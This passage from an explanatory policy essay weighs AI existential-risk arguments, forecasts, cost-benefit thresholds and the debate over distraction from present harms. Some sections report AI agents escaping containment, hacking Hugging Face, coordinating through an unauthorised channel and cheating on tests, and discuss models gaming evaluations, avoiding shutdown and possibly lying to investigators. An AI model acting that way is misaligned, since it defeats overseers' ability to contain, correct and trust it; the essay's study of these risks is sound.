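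In this scenario, the damage comes from connected systems that make one another's failures worse, so no single AI system has to be superintelligent or have goals of its own. Kasirzadeh points to real cascades, such as the failure of one power station spreading through an electrical grid, or a trading error setting off a chain of automated trades. These show that small failures can spread a long way, but power grids and markets have recovered from such failures, and her hypothesis requires a lasting collapse.

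Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is evidence that disruption spreads, not that it is irreversible. She acknowledges that researchers still lack ways to identify the thresholds, models of how the harms interact, and tests of those models against historical data. Without these, the scenario is a coherent possibility, but researchers can't reliably estimate its probability.

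Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios portray society as too passive. Nearly all the feedback in them makes matters worse, and hardly anybody organises effective resistance or changes course. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and demand new policies. This makes a smooth slide into collapse less likely, but Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict. Fear can bring about the feared outcome, as when a bank fails because customers who expect it to fail all withdraw their money.

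If the accumulative hypothesis is right, rules on privacy, fraud and employment are also policies against existential risk. The connection is probably closest for employment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper on how different AI catastrophes could unfold, describes how AI could take over people's jobs until they can no longer afford basic necessities and have lost control over their lives. Because most people want capable AI, it is hard to prevent this by blocking its development. Governments would mostly have to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met, which they might do anyway to help the unemployed.

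Sienicki and Sienicki note, however, that people who hand work to machines may keep the right to make the important decisions and the practical ability to replace the systems they rely on. In that case, they have not yet permanently lost control. This distinction matters when choosing policies. Generous unemployment benefits would relieve a present harm without preserving anyone's ability to take a decision back from an AI system. A rule that hospitals and ministries must be able to operate without their AI supplier might preserve that ability without relieving a present harm.

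Kasirzadeh proposes different measures for accumulative and decisive risk, and does not claim that dealing with ordinary harms would also deal with a superintelligence. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. For decisive risk, she wants centralised control similar to nuclear nonproliferation, with international monitoring and emergency plans. A government that took both risks seriously would have to set up both the network and the centralised controls.

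### Whether practice builds capacity

The 2016 White House committee thought attacking present problems was the best way to prepare for speculative ones. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, Müller and Spielkamp make a similar case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They want today's decisions to build institutions that can handle whatever problems come later. They describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to coordinate, and humanity can no longer respond to existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, but give no evidence for the individual links.

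Britain and the United States both created new bodies to examine frontier models. If work on present harms had built the capacity to do this, they might have turned instead to the bodies that enforce privacy and discrimination law.

The British body began in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* describes it as a start-up within government, meant to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Computer Weekly reported that its early researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security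 Institute*.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for the institute to test for bias, privacy harms and manipulation, drawing on work by existing bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. But it listed these separately from tests for loss of control, which would check whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene. It also said the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator.

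The American case gives the capacity claim a little more support. The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency with long experience of measurement. The Trump administration has since renamed the institute twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre concentrates on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The description of its work in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* does not mention bias or privacy.

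NIST also runs a wider consortium of companies and universities, with separate task groups for bias and for chemical and biological security, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. Both kinds of testing need some of the same skills, such as choosing representative questions, keeping them out of the model's training data and deciding what counts as a bad answer. But knowing what to ask is more specialised, and experience of investigating discriminatory lenders would not help much in writing questions about chemistry. When the company Scale AI worked with the American centre on a test of whether models give dangerous help with chemistry, experts had to curate its 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

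Experience enforcing rules on present harms might help governments get AI companies to cooperate. A privacy regulator can typically demand documents, inspect a company's systems and impose fines, and its staff know how to deal with firms that withhold information. Bodies that test frontier models are stronger in technical skill than in legal power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the American centre with some of the best technical talent in Washington, but says that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to it. Ordinary enforcement could therefore contribute mainly legal power, and the habit of using it, to frontier testing. This is an inference from what the two kinds of body do, and there is little direct evidence of how well such experience transfers.

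Work on present harms can prepare governments for extreme risks only if they learn from it fast enough. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. If practice on present harms improves oversight by a tenth each year while AI's abilities double, governments become more competent and still fall further behind. Neither oversight nor AI ability has an agreed measure, and a widening gap does not prove danger, because existing safeguards may be stronger than needed.

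### What a bias audit cannot find

Someone worried about losing control of AI can object that a bias audit would never detect a system pursuing its own goals. An examiner might audit recruitment software by submitting thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, and comparing the results. This works because the software handles test applications exactly as it handles real ones. A more capable system with its own goals might recognise the test and behave well until it was over, so a company could pass every bias audit without learning whether its model would resist being switched off. This worry has some basis in current systems, since the American centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

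Supporters of the capacity claim can reply that, besides requiring a particular test, an audit law can give independent examiners access to a model, require the company to keep records, and let an official demand changes. A government with these arrangements can add a test for deception much sooner than one starting from nothing. Kasirzadeh offers a technical parallel. Researchers who wanted to understand how models reach unfair decisions worked on making them interpretable, and others now study the internal workings of advanced models for signs of more extreme dangers. She adds that researchers still need to find out what else such methods require before they can deal with catastrophic risks.

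The reply is convincing about institutions, but it doesn't explain where the test itself would come from. Somebody has to decide that deception is worth testing for, hire people who know how, and pay for the computing time. Concern about biased recruitment gives a government no reason to do any of this. Existential risk is one reason to do it, so taking that risk seriously can change what a government does, even if it already has an excellent audit law.

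The objection is weaker for accumulative risk, which doesn't require any system to have goals of its own. A bias audit is still limited there because it examines one product at a time, while the danger comes from interactions among many products.

### Safety research in ordinary products

Work on extreme risks has also helped with present ones. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both listed vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute in their documentation for new models. Such vulnerabilities matter to anyone who uses the models.

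The most influential example is training from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way to teach an AI system a goal that is hard to write as a formula. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the one that looked closer to a backflip. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and the robot's software then trained to earn high scores from that model. The researchers were partly motivated by long-term safety, because a powerful system with a badly specified goal could do great damage.

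By 2022 OpenAI was using the technique to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. It made them more helpful and less likely to produce abuse or dangerous advice. But people often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to flatter. The technique also probably intensified the commercial race that many safety researchers fear, by making chatbots useful enough to sell widely. And it has not solved the problem that partly inspired it, since Christiano now warns that training models to earn high scores is teaching some of them to cheat.

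## Whether the risk is known well enough to guide regulation

Licences for AI developers and limits on the pace of research are worth having only if the extreme risk is large enough, so legislators voting on them need some idea of how large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can provide a reliable estimate.

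They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results. Governments are different because they can restrict what people do and owe them an explanation for it. If two strangers announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence, however precise the number.

### Where a probability could come from

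Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the answer by 20 per cent. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have used other cases, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

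Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use these to work out how often large ones occur. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

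That leaves judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

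Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind. They also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative modelling.

A forecaster's good record on other questions would not show that their estimate of existential risk can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Detecting this error would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and about a trillion using the Brier score, both standard rules for scoring forecasts.

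The numbers are so large because the fault affects few forecasts and worsens the score only slightly on each. If the floor is ε, here 0.01, the better forecaster's average advantage is roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage grows as the inverse square of that advantage, so it is roughly 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², under the Brier rule.

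Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also discourages forecasters from giving very low estimates, since it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons forecasters might aim too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

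In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. The essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to do good if it is high as well. This is a fair criticism of the essay's confidence about restrictions, although it does not provide an estimate of the risk.

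### Forecasts since 2022

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 of the 172 questions and found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a track record would be little help.

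Another result counts against their advice that anyone who insists on using such figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while the experts gave it 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts put it at 8.6 per cent. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Underestimating progress does not prove that the superforecasters underestimated the risk of extinction, but the two are connected, since their estimate of that risk more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI with human-level general abilities would arrive by 2070.

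Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a newer panel about a less extreme outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers. The median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A disaster that killed a billion people would meet this definition but leave more than seven billion alive, so these are not forecasts of extinction.

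Other surveys use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A million deaths would count as catastrophic, as would $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. A legislator who hears of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore needs to know which kind of outcome the experts mean.

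### What AI researchers worry about

In April 2026, *Nature* published a report on whether the increasingly loud warnings of AI doom were realistic. It drew on a survey described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 described in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, 10 per cent for misuse, 9 per cent for misinformation and 7 per cent for jobs.

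O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their survey that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, and that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not the field's main worry, but because it asked for a single greatest worry, it is poor evidence about how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher could name a different worry and still think extinction likely enough to justify precautions.

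The 3 per cent figure also leaves out closely related answers. In the fuller list that team member Karanam published in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential risk accounts for 3.4 per cent of answers, alignment and control for 4 per cent, superintelligent or sentient systems for 2 per cent and human disempowerment for 1 per cent. Some answers fell into more than one category, so these four together make up at most about 10 per cent, roughly the same as malicious use. All the answers date from two years before the incidents of 2026.

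A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, a question the 2024 survey avoided. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could foresee the future and conceals how uncertain they are. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that participants were invited to speculate without being told how extinction would come about. The number from the 2023 survey therefore has little support.

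### Whether capable AI would seek power

Legislators who distrust the risk estimates can still ask whether the proposed mechanism makes sense. In the most common account, capable AI systems will try to gain power at people's expense because power makes nearly any goal easier to achieve. Philosophers call this idea about the usefulness of power instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines its leading defences and finds that none of them establishes enough to support the argument.

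It is easy to show that power would help agents with many different goals. It is harder to show that they would pursue it, and harder still that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and for most people that isn't just because they expect to fail.

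Those who expect AI to go that far often point to errors in training. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours to test its drugs. Researchers have observed harmless versions of this problem, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that such examples involve very simple systems or crudely specified goals. A language model, he argues, learns from a vast range of human writing that an instruction to cure cancer has unstated limits. When he put Russell's example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

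Others have tried to prove the point mathematically. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that can be switched off. Suppose that ten outcomes are possible, and the agent is off in one and on in the other nine. If we assign ten different values to these outcomes at random, the agent will be on in the most valuable outcome nine times out of ten. In those cases, an agent that maximises value would avoid being switched off. The theorem is more general, but it relies on a similar count of the possible ways to assign values.

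Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing control of the world, and an agent might keep its options open in order to help people. Second, the count is easy to manipulate. If engineers added a thousand harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep, the same reasoning would predict that most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. Third, developers don't assign values by shuffling. A person who helps an old lady across the road could in principle have valued robbing her or harming her in many other ways, but that doesn't make the helper's good behaviour a matter of luck.

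Thorstad draws a limited conclusion for policy. Concern about existential risk helped bring about an international summit in 2023, donations of more than $600 million to one campaigning institute, and California's bill SB 1047. He thinks the people who are concerned now need to give an argument strong enough to justify this much interest. He also notes that doubts about the risk make other causes, such as poverty and global health, relatively more attractive.

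The paper is persuasive about the theorems, since counting possible values provides little evidence about the values that training produces. But a gap in the argument for a danger does not show that the danger is small. Thorstad tests whether a wide range of intelligent agents would be *likely* to seek catastrophic power, whereas a regulator may have reason to act on a much lower chance that a single agent would.

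### A low bar for an extreme loss

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk fearmongering and urged attention to present harms.

Price follows another philosopher, Heather Douglas, in arguing that a decision should take account of how bad each kind of mistake would be. An emergency department admits many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending a real patient home could be fatal. A criminal court accepts the opposite kind of mistake and lets some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Price thinks missing a warning of extinction would be so bad that those who want to dismiss the risk have to meet the higher standard of proof.

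Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Only seven lives were at stake, so Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, perhaps that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

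He answers the complaint that AI risk has no objective probability by arguing that nobody had large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and that decision-makers regularly have to use rough expert judgments. This is true, but the two cases differ greatly in degree. The shuttle's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI system that might cause extinction.

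Another objection is that a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the loss. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of eternal reward is a reason to believe in God. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but that answer depends on the expert guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The estimate of the loss may also come from an interested party. Writing in The New Indian Express about AI companies' calls for a slowdown, Aditya Sinha pointed out that a large enough loss justifies any pause, and that the party asking for the pause is the one asserting the loss.

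Narayanan and Kapoor require, roughly, strong evidence of a risk before governments restrict AI, while Price thinks the possibility of extinction is serious enough to act on before it is confirmed. Which standard fits depends on how restrictive the measure is. Banning a whole class of research needs stronger evidence than asking a company to report an escape by one of its AI systems, because a ban restricts people far more.

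### The break-even probability

In the flood example, a precaution was worth taking if the fall in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the loss, exceeded the cost. A rule for AI needs two more quantities, because it may remove only part of the risk and may do harm if no catastrophe was coming. It is worth adopting when

p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × H

The rule breaks even when p, the yearly chance of catastrophe, equals (C + H) / (rL + H). Here r is the share of that chance the rule removes, L is the loss from a catastrophe, C is the yearly cost of the rule, and H is the harm the rule does in a year when no catastrophe would have happened even without it.

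If the United States counts only the lives of its 340 million residents and values each at $13 million, the deaths of all of them would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. American agencies use similar values per life when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth the money. The Department of Transportation's was $13.7 million in 2024. A rule that costs $10 billion a year, removes a tenth of the risk and does no other harm would break even if the yearly probability of that loss were about 1 in 44,000.

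At the break-even point, each resident pays about $29 to reduce their own risk of death that year by 1 in 440,000. People make comparable trades when they buy a safer car. The calculation doesn't require anyone to pay $4.4 quadrillion, which no country could do, since it is more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people now alive, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. They thought that adding the value of all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people today, which a democratic government could not accept. By their argument, a legislator who rejects longtermism still has reason to spend a great deal on prevention.

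The result changes sharply when the rule does harm or works badly:

| Share of risk removed (r) | Harm if no catastrophe was coming (H) | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1 in 44,000 |
| 10% | $100 billion | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.1% | None | 1 in 440 |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 1 in 41 |
| Zero or negative | None or more | No probability is high enough |

Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' median estimate in the tournament is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' is about 1 in 2,600. These annual figures can be compared with the thresholds only roughly, because the risk may be concentrated in particular decades. Both groups should support the harmless rule that removes a tenth of the risk. If that rule instead did $100 billion of harm, only the AI experts should support it. Neither group should support a harmless rule that removes only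 a thousandth of the risk.

The disagreement among forecasters therefore matters greatly for some rules and not at all for others. Justifying a cheap and effective rule does not require an extreme estimate of the risk, though someone sceptical enough would still reject the rule. At the high end, Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is more than 1 in 100 a year, enough to justify every rule in the table except those that remove none of the risk and the harmful one that removes a thousandth of it.

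By this kind of calculation, a rule that removed a tenth of a 1 per cent yearly risk would be worth about $4.4 trillion a year, roughly a seventh of American output. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to make decisions on that scale from numbers with no method behind them.

Their other objection may be more damaging, because it concerns r. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and if they are right, a higher p strengthens the case against them. Nobody has measured r for any proposed rule. The experts who estimated p were not estimating how much a licence or an audit would help, and their estimates already include some guess about what governments will do. Much of the public argument is about p, although an error of a factor of a hundred in r moves the threshold as far as the same error in p.

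An essay in Breakthrough Journal proposes judging AI safety by catastrophes short of extinction, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. The break-even probability is higher for smaller disasters. For one that killed a million Americans, the harmless rule that removes a tenth of the risk would break even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 130. But smaller disasters are more likely, and researchers can learn more about them from past wars, epidemics and industrial accidents.

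### Ranges instead of a single number

A government could avoid committing to one value of p. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends separating chance from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at least two do not, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

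A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Two experts may both say 25 per cent when one has strong evidence on both sides and the other has almost none. The second might give 0.1 per cent of the total weight to catastrophe, 0.3 per cent to no catastrophe and 99.6 per cent to ignorance, and still arrive at 25 per cent because the first two weights are in a ratio of one to three. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

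The answers can settle some decisions. A bet on the star that needs only a 1 in 10 chance is good whatever the hidden sides show, and one that needs a 9 in 10 chance is bad. For bets in between, the evidence is not enough to decide. For extinction, the range may be so wide that it contains nearly every threshold in the table. A legislator could then use Lohn's method to see how little anyone knows, but not to decide how to vote.

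### How much evidence a rule needs

Two papers published in 2025 disagree about what governments should do with so little evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should base AI rules on evidence and use policy to produce more of it, for instance by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting independent researchers.

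In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to the wider call for evidence-based rules. They agreed that evidence is essential but warned that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues proposed 15 regulatory goals, all meant to help governments find and study AI risks.

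The precedents show that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is an excuse. They also differ from extinction because researchers could eventually count cases of lung cancer and measure the warming of the atmosphere, whereas nobody will ever collect data on human extinctions. A government that waits for that kind of proof will never act, since it can at most get evidence about the steps that could lead to extinction.

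Both papers support rules that would produce such evidence, including better access for outside researchers. These rules cost little and probably do little harm, so by the break-even calculation even a small probability of catastrophe would justify them. If they also help with present harms, they are justified without any such probability. The disagreement matters more for a rule that forbids something before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

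### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped the environment meant to contain them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised channel. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on their tests, and that some had accepted failure at their own task to help the group.

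One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, compared the incident with those of six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), researchers warned that AI systems could soon be more powerful than people and not care whether humanity survives. Breakthrough Journal gives a more ordinary explanation, that training had rewarded undetected cheating and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, with its usual commercial safeguards switched off.

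These accounts are compatible. The ordinary explanation accounts for how the behaviour arose, and it is not very reassuring if other companies train their systems in the same way. But it also makes the incident weak evidence of how commercial products behave under normal safeguards.

Sienicki and Sienicki break a typical path to extinction into steps: an AI system behaves dangerously, it causes real damage, the damage spreads widely, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and survival or recovery fails. The 2026 incident is direct evidence for the dangerous behaviour and for damage to another company. It is partial evidence that people may fail to notice in time, since the agents' activity went undetected for two months. It is not evidence for a worldwide catastrophe or a failure to recover, and nobody has shown that the agents aimed at either. "More than 50% of the way"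 is therefore one investigator's impression, and no scale exists to measure it.

The incident weakens one part of Thorstad's case. He relied on what a language model said when asked about an atrocity, but a model can give the right answer to a moral question and still behave badly. Far more capable models have now broken instructions while pursuing a task. His main objection still holds, because cheating on a test and hacking a company fall far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

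OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and confined it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

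OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The decision shows that OpenAI took the failure of containment seriously, but not that the model would have caused a catastrophe. The pause therefore gives regulators more information about C than about p, since it suggests that short stops are affordable. It leaves r uncertain, because one company's pause removes little risk if its competitors carry on.

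On 30 September, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Policymakers do not yet routinely get these facts. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies choose whether to report such incidents.

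## Whether attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms

Legislators have limited time for hearings, and foundations have limited money for grants. The distraction hypothesis is that concern about extinction takes up time and money that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms such as discrimination or fraud. If so, that concern does damage now, whether or not AI could ever cause extinction, and a drawback of any measure against existential risk is the work on present harms left undone.

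The hypothesis is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a parliamentary committee held four hearings on AI last year, all about present harms, and holds ten this year, six about present harms and four about extinction. Present harms are getting more attention than before, but the extinction hearings have still displaced some of it if the committee would otherwise have held all ten on present harms. They have displaced none if it would have used those four hearings for an unrelated subject such as fisheries.

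Critics make the claim at four levels:

- **Individual concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs.
- **Media and research agendas.** Journalists and researchers neglect present harms to work on extinction.
- **Funding.** Donors and governments move money from one to the other.
- **Government attention.** Officials and legislators spend their time on future dangers and leave current ones alone.

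Attention to extinction could reduce foundation funding for work on present harms without making voters less concerned about those harms. Voters can worry about both, but a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other.

### How the complaint developed

Crawford and Calo made an early and prominent version of this argument in *Nature* in October 2016, when they argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They wrote that hospitals and courts were adopting AI without agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. Both had helped to organise the workshops behind that month's White House report.

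One of their examples was a system that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but told doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. Finding such a fault requires studying the hospital as well as the software. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more research of this kind, so their complaint was mainly about research agendas and funding.

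Two open letters in 2023 brought the complaint to a wider public. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of current AI, replied that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias or apocalypses, and said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power (DAIR 2023). The letter did include questions about propaganda and lost jobs. Another reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, accepted that misinformation, effects on work and safety were real problems but objected to how the letter presented them.

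In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), a Fortune columnist did not rule out extinction but was much more worried that AI would slowly damage society, as social media had. Nature's June editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doomsday was weakening the case for regulation and letting executives and technologists dominate the debate.

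By October 2023, critics were also accusing people focused on extinction risk of diverting governments from present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that month that putting hypothetical harms first would shift resources and legislative attention.

Most critics did not explain how the diversion would work. Blake Richards and three co-authors tried to in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that present harms lose attention. Talk of extinction might instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more curious about everything AI does. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) replied to the critics that there was no need to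 choose between extinction and present harms.

The complaint persisted into November 2026, when Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, spoke to Axios. In Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mollick said people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he feared that panic about AI killing everyone would make it impossible to discuss anything else. He wanted policies to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and more thought about its benefits in schools and health care. Unlike many earlier critics, he accepts the danger and objects only to how much attention it gets.

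### Experiments with headlines

The most direct test of the hypothesis concerns individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

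Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

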